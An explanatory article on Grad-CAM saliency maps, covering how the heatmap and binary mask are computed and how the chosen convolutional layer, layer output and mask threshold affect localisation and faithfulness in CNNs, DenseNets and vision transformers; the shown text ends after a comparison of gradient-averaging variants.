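# Why Grad-CAM explanations depend on the choice of convolutional layer and mask threshold, and how this affects their usefulness

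## How Grad-CAM produces a heatmap and a mask

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, shows which parts of an image led a neural network to its answer. For a photograph and a class such as "tiger cat", it produces a heatmap, which is a grid of importance values that software usually enlarges and lays over the photograph in colour. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method as a generalisation of class activation mapping (CAM), an earlier method that works only on networks of one design. Grad-CAM doesn't require changing or retraining the network, which helps explain why applied fields have adopted it. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026) uses it on a model that outlines brain tumours in three-dimensional scans, and *On Thin Ice* (2025) uses two closely related methods on a detector that finds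 animals in aerial photographs.

Some users view the heatmap only as a coloured overlay, but those who want an outline or a box need a binary mask. They make it by choosing a threshold and keeping only the region where the heatmap values are at or above it.

### Feature maps and the shrinking grid

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes an image in layers, each of which slides small learned filters across its input. A filter is a block of weights, often 3×3 positions wide and as deep as the number of channels entering the layer. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) explains that a 3×3 filter has 27 weights when applied to a colour photograph, which has red, green and blue channels, and that the same weights are used at every position. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds the products. The resulting values, called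 activations, form a feature map, or channel. Because the filter stays the same as it slides, moving an object to the right in the photograph also moves its activations to the right in the feature map, a property that Grad-CAM relies on.

Filters in the first layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and filters in deep layers to object parts or whole objects. A classifier turns the feature maps from the last convolutional layer into one number per class, the class score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

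The grid of activations gets coarser through the network's layers. In VGG-16, a widely used network from *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the input is 224 pixels wide and high. The 3×3 filters don't change the grid size, but each of the five max-pooling layers halves the width and height, giving 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7. A max-pooling layer does this by taking the largest value in each 2×2 window and moving two positions between windows (a "stride" of 2). The 50-layer ResNet in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) goes through the same five sizes, but only one of its halvings comes from a pooling layer. The other four come from filters with a stride of 2.

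The network partly makes up for its loss of spatial detail with more channels, which can represent a greater variety of features. ResNet-50 has 256 channels at the end of its 56×56 stage and 2,048 at the end of its 7×7 stage. *Learning in Wilson-Cowan model for metapopulation* (2024) lists VGG-16 as having 256 channels on the 56×56 grid and 512 on the next two grids.

Meanwhile each activation comes to depend on more of the picture. Its receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width $r$ of this region for a network whose layers form a single chain:

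$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the filter width of layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$. Each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the product of all earlier strides. The first two layers of VGG-16 add 2 pixels each, which gives a receptive field of 5. By the fifth block the earlier strides multiply to 16, so a single 3×3 layer adds 32 pixels. The last convolutional layer reaches 196 pixels, and the pooling layer after it brings the total to 212, which matches the paper's table. For ResNet-50 the paper gives 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the image.

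The table compares cell width and receptive field size for a 224-pixel image. The cell width is 224 divided by the grid width, and the formula gives the receptive field sizes.

| Grid | Width of one cell | Share of the image per cell | Where VGG-16 has this grid | Receptive field there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56×56 | 4 pixels | 0.03% | end of the third block | 40 pixels |
| 28×28 | 8 pixels | 0.13% | end of the fourth block | 92 pixels |
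| 14×14 | 16 pixels | 0.5% | last convolutional layer | 196 pixels |
| 7×7 | 32 pixels | 2% | after the last pooling layer | 212 pixels |

An overlay colours only the cell, although the activation behind it may depend on nearly everything in the picture. This convention is partly justified, because pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the activation through many more paths than pixels at its edge. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) finds that the influence falls off roughly like a bell curve, so the effective region is only a fraction of the theoretical one. That region can still be wider than a cell, so a bright cell in a deep layer is best read as marking an approximate area without a sharp boundary.

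### From gradients to a heatmap

Grad-CAM computes its heatmap from the feature maps and gradients of one layer, called the target layer. The gradient of an activation is how much the class score would change if that activation changed slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients for all of the layer's activations in one backward pass.

First it averages the gradients of each feature map over all positions. For class $c$ and feature map $A^k$, with $y^c$ the class score before softmax and $Z$ the number of cells in the grid, the result is the channel weight

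$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\,\partial y^c/\partial A_{ij}^k}{Z}$$

Then it multiplies every feature map by its channel weight, adds up the products cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The heatmap $L^c$ has the same spatial grid as the target layer.

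A layer with two channels on a 2×2 grid is enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose the activations are

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

and the gradients of the class score are

$$G^1=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.5\\0.3&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.1&-0.3\\0&-0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradients of the first channel add up to 1.6, so its weight is 1.6 / 4 = 0.4. Those of the second add up to −0.8, which gives a weight of −0.2. The weighted sum and the heatmap are then

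$$0.4\,A^1-0.2\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2.0&0.6\\0.4&-0.8\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;L^c=\begin{pmatrix}2.0&0.6\\0.4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first channel raises the class score and is strongest at the top left, so the heatmap peaks there. The second channel lowers the class score and is strongest at the bottom right, where the weighted sum is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients into a single weight for the whole grid, so differences between cells in the heatmap come only from the activations.

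Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU because they want the map to show only the features that raise the class score, and negative cells probably belong to other things in the picture. They also tested the ReLU on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by drawing a box from each heatmap and comparing it with the box that people had drawn. The error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it.

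The score $y^c$ doesn't have to be for an image class. It can be any output with a gradient, such as a word in a caption or the answer to a question about the picture. The tumour model outputs a score at every point of the scan, so *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* adds up the scores of the target class and takes the gradient of the sum. The two formulas stay the same except for a third index for depth.

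"Pooling" can refer to three different operations here. Pooling layers, such as those in VGG-16, shrink the grid inside the network by keeping one value per small window. Global average pooling replaces a whole feature map with its average. ResNet does this once, just before its classifier, while VGG-16 passes its last grid to fully connected layers instead. Both operations act on activations and are part of how the network makes its prediction. Grad-CAM averages gradients to produce the explanation, which doesn't change the prediction. The original paper also calls this global average pooling because the arithmetic is the same. Using the maximum gradient instead of the average hardly changed the paper's box error (59.96%).

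In networks that do end in global average pooling, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer reproduces CAM up to a constant factor.

### From a heatmap to a mask

A 7×7 or 14×14 grid is too small to lay over a photograph, so the next step is to enlarge it. Most implementations use bilinear interpolation by default, as *Winsor-CAM* (2025) notes. This gives each pixel an average of the four nearest cell values, weighted towards the nearer cells. Nearest-neighbour enlargement instead copies each cell's value into a square block, which looks cruder but shows how little spatial detail the network supplied.

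Normalisation usually follows. Min–max normalisation subtracts the smallest value in the heatmap and divides by the range, so that the result runs from 0 to 1. The example above becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.3\\0.2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Normalisation removes the heatmap's absolute scale. If all the gradients had been a hundred times smaller, the normalised heatmap would be identical. A class that the network gives hardly any support can therefore get the same bright red peak as one it predicts with high confidence. The colours only rank places within one heatmap, so comparing them between images, classes or layers is unsafe.

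Applying a threshold turns this graded map into a mask. In the example, a threshold of 0.15 highlights three of the four cells, 0.25 highlights two, and 0.5 highlights one. The mask therefore covers 75%, 50% or 25% of the image, even though the network and the heatmap are the same in each case.

Interpolation also affects where the edge of the mask falls. If the 2×2 grid covers a 224-pixel image, the centres of the two upper cells are 112 pixels apart, and the enlarged heatmap falls evenly from 1 to 0.3 between them. It passes 0.5 at 80 pixels from the left-hand centre, which is 24 pixels beyond the border between the cells. The averaging rule and the threshold produce the smooth outline there. The same happens on a real 7×7 grid, but over smaller distances, since the centres are 32 pixels apart. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, point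 out that such enlargement introduces artefacts and hides fine detail. They give the example of a dermatologist judging whether the border of a mole is irregular, for whom a heatmap that marks the mole's general area is no help.

When the task calls for a box, the mask may consist of several separate patches, so the usual procedure keeps only the largest connected region (the largest group of highlighted pixels that touch one another) and draws the tightest box around it. Selvaraju and colleagues used this procedure with a threshold of 15% of the heatmap's maximum. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), which introduced CAM, used it with a threshold of 20%.

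### Scoring the result

Researchers commonly compare a mask or box with a labelled object by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If the labelled object in the small example fills the two upper cells, and we treat the cells as plain blocks, the mask at threshold 0.25 matches the object exactly, so its IoU is 1. At 0.15 the mask includes an extra cell and the IoU falls to 2/3. At 0.5 it misses one of the object's cells and the IoU is 1/2. Localization tests on ImageNet typically count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so the choice of mask threshold can determine whether a box counts as correct.

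Grid size seems to affect this score too. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, another CNN, so that its final grid went from 7×7 to 14×14. Box error fell from 60.09% to 56.40%, although the altered network was worse at naming the object. They attribute the gain to the finer grid, but they had also added a new layer and retrained the network, so the comparison does not isolate the grid's effect.

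*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which needs no threshold because it uses only the heatmap's highest point. If that point falls on a labelled object of the class in question, the heatmap scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. Accuracy is the share of hits, averaged over classes. The test allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object, because CAM's heatmaps were only 7 cells across on the shorter side and would otherwise have been at a disadvantage.

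Pointing scores should be compared with a baseline, such as always pointing at the centre of the image. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of test photographs, this baseline scores 69.5%, since photographers tend to put their subject in the centre. CAM on GoogLeNet scored 80.8%. A more informative test of the method uses a harder subset, in which the objects are small and share the picture with objects of other classes. On this subset, the baseline scored 42.6% and CAM 61.9%.

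Selvaraju and colleagues objected that the pointing game never penalises a heatmap for highlighting something when the class is absent. In their version, the method may reject a class if the heatmap's maximum is too low, and a correct rejection counts as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% on this test, against 60.30% for the contrastive variant of Zhang and colleagues' own method. This rule only works on raw heatmap values, because min–max normalisation sets every maximum to 1.

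IoU and the pointing game both measure localisation, which is how well a heatmap or mask matches the object's position as marked by people. Faithfulness is how well the heatmap matches what the network used, whether or not people would have used it. Domeniconi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network trained to find tumours in X-rays. If every training image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, the network will learn to rely on the cross. A heatmap that highlights the cross is then faithful, but a doctor would call it wrong and it would score poorly on any localisation measure.

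In a small experiment, Birchfield put a white square in the top-left corner of every automobile picture in a training set of cats and automobiles. The trained network correctly classified 98% of test images with the square but only 63% of those without it, so it relied on the square. On every test image with the square, the Grad-CAM heatmap peaked inside it. Each of these heatmaps would count as a miss in the pointing game if the car were elsewhere in the picture. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) argues more generally that misses may be the most informative cases, because they can reveal that a network uses the background. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) likewise treats the pointing game as a test of localisation only, since a detector may use regions outside the object's box.

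Faithfulness is harder to measure, because for ordinary photographs nobody knows in advance which pixels the network used. Researchers usually alter the image instead and measure how the class score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch at a time and checked whether the patches that changed the score most also ranked highly in the heatmap. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 means identical rankings. Grad-CAM did better than CAM, but the agreement was still weak. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends running this kind of test alongside the pointing game, to catch networks that are accurate for reasons no person would guess.

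Once the user has named a class, the formulas and the software's defaults determine most of the steps from photograph to mask, but not the target layer or the threshold. $A^k$ can stand for the feature maps of any convolutional layer, so VGG-16, which has thirteen, can produce thirteen heatmaps for the same image and class. The mask from each heatmap also changes as the threshold moves between 0 and 1. In practice, people choose the layer by hand. *On Thin Ice* uses the last block of the detector's backbone, while the brain-tumour study computes heatmaps at several layers, including the bottleneck in the middle of the network and two blocks nearer its output.

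## The case for using the last convolutional layer

Most people who use Grad-CAM compute it at the last convolutional layer, as the original paper did. Birchfield still teaches this as the typical choice, and *Combi-CAM* (2026), which deals with networks that estimate where a photograph was taken, says the method is typically applied only there. The usual justification is that deep layers encode information about the class while retaining information about position. A mathematical argument for this choice is stronger but applies to fewer networks.

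### Class meaning and position

A heatmap for "tiger cat" needs feature maps that encode both what is in the picture and where it is. Selvaraju and colleagues expect the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between the two. Early filters detect edges and colours that occur on cats, dogs and sofas, so no weighting of those channels can separate the cat cleanly from its surroundings. But a late channel that is active mainly on cats' faces can get a large positive weight for "tiger cat", and its activations then mark where the cat is.

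The end of the convolutional part is the deepest point at which a heatmap is possible, because the layers after it don't preserve position. In VGG-16, these are three fully connected layers. The first treats the last grid as a single list of 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers, and each of its 4,096 outputs is a weighted sum of the whole list. Such an output doesn't correspond to any particular place in the picture, so it can't be used to colour one part rather than another.

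Selvaraju and colleagues computed heatmaps for "tiger cat" at different convolutional layers of VGG-16 and of AlexNet, an older and shallower network. The deepest layer usually produced the best-looking heatmaps, and localisation got progressively worse towards the input. They attribute this to the small receptive fields of shallow layers, which mainly capture local features that are important for the next layers. Domeniconi and colleagues also describe heatmaps from shallow layers as noisy and less discriminative.

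The original comparison was purely visual and used an example of one class. The same appendix gives bounding-box errors for other design choices, such as leaving out the ReLU, but not for the choice of layer. Measuring pointing-game accuracy at each layer would be a firmer test. The "best-looking" map is the one closest to where a person sees the cat, so the comparison provides evidence about localisation but little about faithfulness.

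### When the heatmap adds up to the class score

The mathematical argument applies to networks such as ResNet, in which the last feature maps go through global average pooling and then a single linear classifier. The classifier multiplies the average of each feature map by a weight $w_k^c$, adds up the products and adds a bias $b^c$:

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}^k + b^c$$

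If one activation in channel $k$ rises by a small amount, the channel's average rises by $1/Z$ of that amount, and the score changes by $w_k^c/Z$ times it. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

In the networks CAM applies to, the gradient of the class score with respect to the last convolutional layer's activations is $w_k^c/Z$ in every cell of channel $k$, so its average over the grid, the channel weight $\alpha_k^c$, is also $w_k^c/Z$. CAM uses $w_k^c$ itself as the channel weight, so the two methods' maps differ only by the factor $Z$, which normalisation removes. Selvaraju and colleagues give this derivation.

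It has a further consequence. Adding up all the cells of the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU removes the negative ones gives

$$\sum_i\sum_j\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}^k = y^c - b^c$$

The map divides the class score, apart from the bias, among the cells of the grid. CAM's map does the same up to the constant $Z$.

The earlier 2×2 example had channel weights of 0.4 and −0.2. Suppose they come from a network of this kind, whose classifier weights are then four times as large, at 1.6 and −0.8. The two feature maps have averages of 2 and 1.25, so the score without the bias is 1.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.25 = 2.2. The map before the ReLU was

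$$\begin{pmatrix}2.0&0.6\\0.4&-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

and its cells also add up to 2.2. The top-left cell contributes 2.0. If the activations in that cell were zero in both channels, the score would fall by exactly 2.0.

This is a good reason to prefer the last layer, because it concerns what the network used and not what looks right to a person. It does have limits:

- The ReLU breaks the sum. The positive cells in the example add up to 3.0, more than the score they are supposed to explain.
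- The exact contributions belong to cells of the last grid, not to the pixels beneath them.
- The sum holds for one class at a time. Two classes with similar classifier weights get similar maps, even if a small difference between those weights decides the prediction.

### Why the sum fails elsewhere

More filters and ReLUs, and often max-pooling, lie between an earlier layer and the class score. These make the gradient differ from cell to cell, as in the original version of the example, where the first channel had gradients of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. In a network made only of linear steps, ReLUs and max-pooling, multiplying each activation by its own gradient and adding up the results recovers the score, apart from terms from the biases. In the example this gives 4.8 for the first channel and −1.9 for the second, or 2.9 in total, while Grad-CAM's averaged weights still give 2.2.

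The values for individual cells are also wrong. Using each cell's own gradients would give the top-left cell 3.5 instead of 2.0 and the bottom-right cell −1.6 instead of −0.8. Even these corrected values hold only for small changes, since a larger change could switch some of the later ReLUs on or off. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the channel weight as a "partial linearization" of the rest of the network. At the last layer of a ResNet, the rest of the network is already linear, so these errors don't occur.

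In VGG-16 and AlexNet the sum fails even at the last convolutional layer, because several fully connected layers follow it. With one hidden fully connected layer, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = \sum_{h\ \text{active}} v_h^c\,u_{h,ijk}$$

where $u_{h,ijk}$ is the weight from the activation to hidden unit $h$, and $v_h^c$ is the weight from that unit to the class score. The weights $u$ are different for every cell, so the gradient depends on position. The set of active hidden units depends on the image, so a channel's weight for "tiger cat" can change from one photograph to the next. VGG-16 also has a max-pooling layer between its last convolution and its first fully connected layer. Only one cell in each 2×2 window gets through it, so at most 49 of the 196 cells in a feature map have a gradient other than zero. Grad-CAM averages over all 196.

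The exact argument therefore doesn't hold for either network in the original layer comparison. This may not matter much for localisation. In the paper's main ImageNet test, which used ten crops of each picture, Grad-CAM had a box error of 56.51% on the ordinary VGG-16, and CAM had 57.20% on a version rebuilt with global average pooling. A box counts as correct only if the network also names the object correctly, and the rebuilt network got the name wrong more often (33.40% against 30.38%). Among correctly named objects, CAM's box was right about 64% of the time and Grad-CAM's about 62%. CAM, the exact method, has a small advantage, but the networks also differ, so the method may not be the reason.

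### Which output of the layer

The phrase "the last convolutional layer" can also refer to more than one output. In code, such a layer usually combines a convolution, a ReLU and often batch normalisation, which after training rescales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts. The outputs of these steps all have the same grid, and Grad-CAM can run on any of them.

The map can differ considerably depending on whether Grad-CAM uses the values before or after the ReLU. Suppose the convolution gives one channel the values 3, −5, 1 and −1 in four cells, which the ReLU turns into 3, 0, 1 and 0. If the gradient after the ReLU is 0.4 everywhere, the channel weight is 0.4, and the channel adds 1.2, 0, 0.4 and 0 to the map. Before the ReLU, the gradient is zero in the two negative cells, because a small change there has no effect on the score. The channel weight falls to 0.2, and the channel adds 0.6,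 −1, 0.2 and −0.2. It therefore subtracts 1 from the second cell, where it had no influence on the prediction. If its weight were negative, it would increase that cell's value instead.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tried all three outputs. Their network answers questions such as what material a particular sphere has, about computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, so they know which object should matter. They scored heatmaps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total value that lies on the right object. If that object covers k pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the k highest-valued pixels that lie on it.

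The batch-normalisation output scored best on mass accuracy and the ReLU output scored best on rank accuracy. The convolution output did slightly worse than the others. Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU output, in networks without batch normalisation.

These differences are hard to interpret because Grad-CAM scored poorly throughout. Its best averages were 0.09 for mass and 0.17 for rank, while layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the score back through the network step by step, reached 0.85 and 0.72. The coarse grid probably contributed. The network's four convolutional layers reduce a 128×128-pixel image to a 7×7 grid, so each cell covers about 330 pixels, while the target object covers only 428 on average. For objects larger than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's scores rose to 0.29 and 0.55. The network also has several fully connected layers after its last convolution,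 so the exact sum doesn't apply to it. The trial shows that the best output depends on the scoring method, but it doesn't show which output to prefer in general.

Negative activations can also cause trouble after the activation function. Two recent networks, CAFormer and ConvFormer, use StarReLU instead of ReLU. StarReLU squares the positive part of its input, multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned bias, so when the bias is negative, the output is negative wherever the input is zero or below. *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans* (Chamas, Khalfaoui-Hassani and Masquelier, 2024) compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with maps from an online game in which players mark the most informative parts of a picture. The rank correlation was 0.61 for ResNet-50, but 0.17 for CAFormer and −0.04 for ConvFormer, which is about what random heatmaps would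 get.

Chamas and colleagues suspect that negative values cancel useful positive ones in the sum over channels. Their modified Grad-CAM applies the ReLU to each weighted feature map before adding the maps together, then sets values below 0.3 of the maximum to zero. The correlations rose to 0.56 for CAFormer and 0.71 for ConvFormer. The correlation for ResNet-50, which has ordinary ReLUs, also rose to 0.71.

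The size of the improvement suggests that the standard formula fails on these networks at the usual layer. It is weaker evidence for the explanation of why the formula fails, since the modification changes two things at once and Chamas and colleagues chose 0.3 because it worked best on the same data. The new order of steps also discards all evidence against a class. In the 2×2 example, the second channel would disappear from the map and the top-right cell would rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

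### Residual and dense networks

Newer convolutional networks have connections that skip over layers, which makes "last" ambiguous in another way. A ResNet consists of blocks, and each block adds the result of its convolutions to its input. The blocks come in sets, and all blocks in a set have the same grid size.

Selvaraju and colleagues examined heatmaps from a 200-layer ResNet. The maps changed little between most neighbouring layers, and changed more where the network reduces the size of its grid. Grad-CAM located both the cat and the dog correctly at the last convolutional layer and in the last set of blocks, but failed in earlier sets. The researchers saw similar trends in ResNets with 18 and 50 layers. This was another visual comparison, and it supports a looser version of the convention, in which any layer in the last set of blocks will do.

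Some researchers interpret "last convolutional layer" even more loosely. *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification* (2025) cites the original Grad-CAM paper on the value of late layers, but averages the heatmaps from the second- and third-to-last layer groups of ResNet-50. For DenseNet-121, its code uses the entire last block as the target layer.

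The exact sum holds only for the feature maps that enter global average pooling. In a ResNet, these are the output of the last block after the addition, and the last convolution inside that block supplies only one of the two terms added. Using the output of the literal last convolutional layer therefore leaves out part of what the classifier receives.

In a DenseNet the omission is much larger. Each layer in a DenseNet block receives the channels of all earlier layers in the block and adds a few of its own. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) compared the final convolution of DenseNet-201 with norm5, a batch-normalisation layer shortly before the pooling, as target layers.

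One study tested whether heatmaps are class-sensitive, meaning that they change with the class being explained. For each image, the test compared the heatmaps for the network's top class and its second choice by measuring how much their highest 5% of pixels overlapped. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. Grad-CAM passed clearly at the final convolution (p < 0.0001) and failed at norm5 (p = 1). Three of the four other existing CAM methods in the study also passed at the final convolution and failed at norm5.

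Williamson and colleagues attribute this to sparse activity at the final convolution, where fewer than 20 channels were active on average, compared with about 1,050 at norm5 and several hundred in the corresponding layers of other networks. They conclude that the few active channels are highly specific to a class, and that a layer closer to the classifier isn't always better.

The channel counts have a simpler explanation, though. Each layer in DenseNet-201 adds 32 channels, and the classifier reads all 1,920 accumulated channels. An average of 18 active channels out of 32 would be 56%, and 1,050 out of 1,920 is 55%, so the final convolution's channels may be no less active than the rest. A heatmap computed at the final convolution covers less than 2% of the channels the classifier reads, so it may leave out most of the reasons for the prediction even if it separates two classes well.

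Class sensitivity and complete coverage of the score thus favour different layers of the same network. A method can also fail the overlap test without being at fault, because the top two classes are often similar. A network that gives two breeds of terrier similar scores may well rely on the dog's head for both. Arras and colleagues similarly argue that heatmaps for different classes should look alike when a network is trained on pictures of single objects, because it processes an image in the same way for all classes until its last linear layer. Grad-CAM also failed the test on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and the newer ConvNeXt, at the layers Williamson and colleagues chose.

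### Vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps of the kind Grad-CAM assumes. ViT-B/16, a standard one, cuts a 224-pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. It adds a class token, which doesn't stand for any part of the image. The tokens then pass through 12 blocks, each with a step called attention that updates every token using information from all the others. After the last block, the classifier uses only the class token.

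To run Grad-CAM on such a model, a user has to treat the numbers in each patch token as channels and arrange the 196 tokens in a 14×14 grid in patch order. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that this rearrangement is only for display and doesn't mean that the network represents the image as a grid. After several rounds of attention, a token may hold information from anywhere in the image, so the assumption that deep layers keep position is much weaker here than in a CNN.

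The last-layer rule can also fail outright. At the output of the final block, the patch tokens have no further influence on the class score, so their gradients are zero. If the channel weights are averages of those gradients, the weights and the heatmap are zero too. Wall and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a terrier rather than a benchmark. Some maps from the final block were nearly blank, while blocks in the middle of the network often gave more plausible maps.

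The feature maps can come from six places in each block, from the first normalisation step to the block's final output. The channel weights can come from the gradients of either the patch tokens or the class token. With 12 blocks, this makes 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 possible heatmaps for one image and one class.

Researchers sometimes settle such choices by comparing results. *LeGrad* (2024), which proposes a different explanation method for transformers, tests Grad-CAM as a baseline with and without the class token in the gradient computation. It treats both versions as valid and keeps the class token, partly because that version scored slightly better. This choice favors the baseline, but it also means that "Grad-CAM" in the paper's results refers to one version among many.

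Many papers leave the choice of layer to software. For transformers, the popular library pytorch-grad-cam takes feature maps from the first normalisation step of a block, before the attention. In the final block, this avoids the problem of zero gradients because the attention step that follows still carries information from the patches to the class token. Wall and colleagues point out that the library comes with no theoretical justification for using Grad-CAM on transformers. They examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers. Of these, 17 cited only the library and 101 cited only methods designed for CNNs. Only 26 justified their adaptation or relied on earlier work that did.

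In CNNs, a single line of code can change which layer Grad-CAM uses. Code that selects the last convolution in VGG-16 gets a 14×14 grid, while code that selects the last module of the convolutional part gets the pooling layer, with a 7×7 grid. In DenseNet-201, the first rule selects the final convolution, where Grad-CAM passed the class-sensitivity test, and the second selects norm5, where it failed.

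### What a fixed convention is good for

Even if all of these objections are correct, the convention can still be defended on practical grounds. If every study uses the same layer, differences between their results are more likely to come from the networks or the methods. Williamson and colleagues argue that the target layer should be "a principled design decision, rather than a fixed convention", but they also compare methods at a shared layer to make the comparison direct.

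A rule set in advance also limits cherry-picking. Wall and colleagues worry that authors with more than a hundred heatmaps to choose from will pick the most convincing one, perhaps without intending to. Arras and colleagues did use each method's best-scoring variant, which for Grad-CAM was the batch-normalisation output on one measure and the ReLU output on the other. They could score the variants because they knew the right answers, but someone explaining an ordinary photograph has no such score to use.

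The argument for using the last convolutional layer is strongest for comparisons within one network. Studies of different networks can all use the last convolutional layer and still measure different things. In VGG-16, that layer produces a 14×14 grid and is followed by three fully connected layers. In DenseNet-201, it supplies 32 of 1,920 channels.

For networks that end in global average pooling and one linear classifier, the derivation gives a more precise rule, which is to use the feature maps that enter the pooling step. There is no equivalent rule for VGG-16 or vision transformers, so researchers who use them need to state exactly which output they took. Wall and colleagues consider it mathematically incomplete to say that a paper "uses Grad-CAM" on a transformer without that information.

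## The case that averaging the gradients is at fault

Grad-CAM's poor results at earlier layers may come from its formula as much as from the layers themselves. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) point out in *There and Back Again* that Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, so every position in a feature map gets the same weight regardless of what the image contains there. If the feature map is active on objects of several classes, the heatmap can't separate them. The last convolutional layer mostly avoids this problem because its features are already fairly specific to one class.

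### One fur detector and two animals

Suppose a channel in a middle layer detects fur, and the photograph shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right. On a two-cell grid, the channel's activations are [1, 1]. The user asks for a heatmap for "cat".

The gradients in the two cells can differ because later layers combine fur with whatever surrounds it. Fur next to a cat's ears strengthens a later cat feature, while fur next to a dog's muzzle strengthens a dog feature, which may lower the cat score. Let the gradients be [0.6, −0.2].

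Grad-CAM averages the gradients to a channel weight of 0.2 and produces the map [0.2, 0.2], in which the dog is as bright as the cat. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives [0.6, −0.2], and after the ReLU only the cat remains. Grad-CAM also applies a ReLU, but only after averaging has removed the dog's negative value.

Both maps add up to 0.4. The averaging has kept the total and put half of it in the wrong place. In general, the position-by-position map differs from Grad-CAM's map (before the ReLU) in each cell by

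$$\sum_k \left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}-\alpha_k^c\right)A_{ij}^k$$

which is 0.4 for the cat and −0.4 for the dog. The difference is zero if the gradients are the same everywhere, as they are just before global average pooling. It is also less harmful if the channel is specific to one class. A channel that responded only to the cat, with activations [1, 0] and the same gradients, would give the map [0.2, 0]. The cat would be dimmer than it should be, but the dog would stay dark.

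If the gradients are [0.5, −0.5], their average is zero and Grad-CAM's map is blank. Yet the fur strongly affects the cat score in both places, and multiplying the activation by the gradient at each position gives [0.5, −0.5]. A blank or faint map at an earlier layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer is irrelevant to the prediction.

This argument is limited because a real layer has many channels. Suppose the same layer also has a muzzle detector with activations [0, 1] and a channel weight of −0.2. Adding its contribution to the fur detector's gives [0.2, 0], which separates the animals even though each channel has only one weight. The diagnosis therefore holds only if the layer as a whole is poor at telling classes apart. Rebuffi and colleagues checked this by training a linear classifier on each layer's features, and accuracy generally rose with depth in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

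### Other ways of summarising the gradients

The original Grad-CAM paper tested several versions of the method on ImageNet, but the results may not settle whether averaging matters. Besides the versions already mentioned, which use the maximum gradient or omit the ReLU, it tested one that averages the absolute gradients. The table lists each version's box error beside the map it would give for the fur detector.

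| Version of Grad-CAM | Box error | Map for gradients [0.6, −0.2] | Map for gradients [0.5, −0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | 59.65% | [0.2, 0.2] | [0, 0] |
| Maximum gradient | 59.96% | [0.6, 0.6] | [0.5, 0.5] |
| Average of absolute gradients | 58.19% | [0.4, 0.4] | [0.5, 0.5] |
| Average gradient, no final ReLU | 74.98% | [0.2, 0.2] | [0, 0] |

The first three errors are within two percentage points of each other. But all these versions reduce a channel's gradients to a single number, so none of them can separate the cat from the dog. The comparison doesn't show whether the gradients should be summarised at all, and it doesn't cover different layers.

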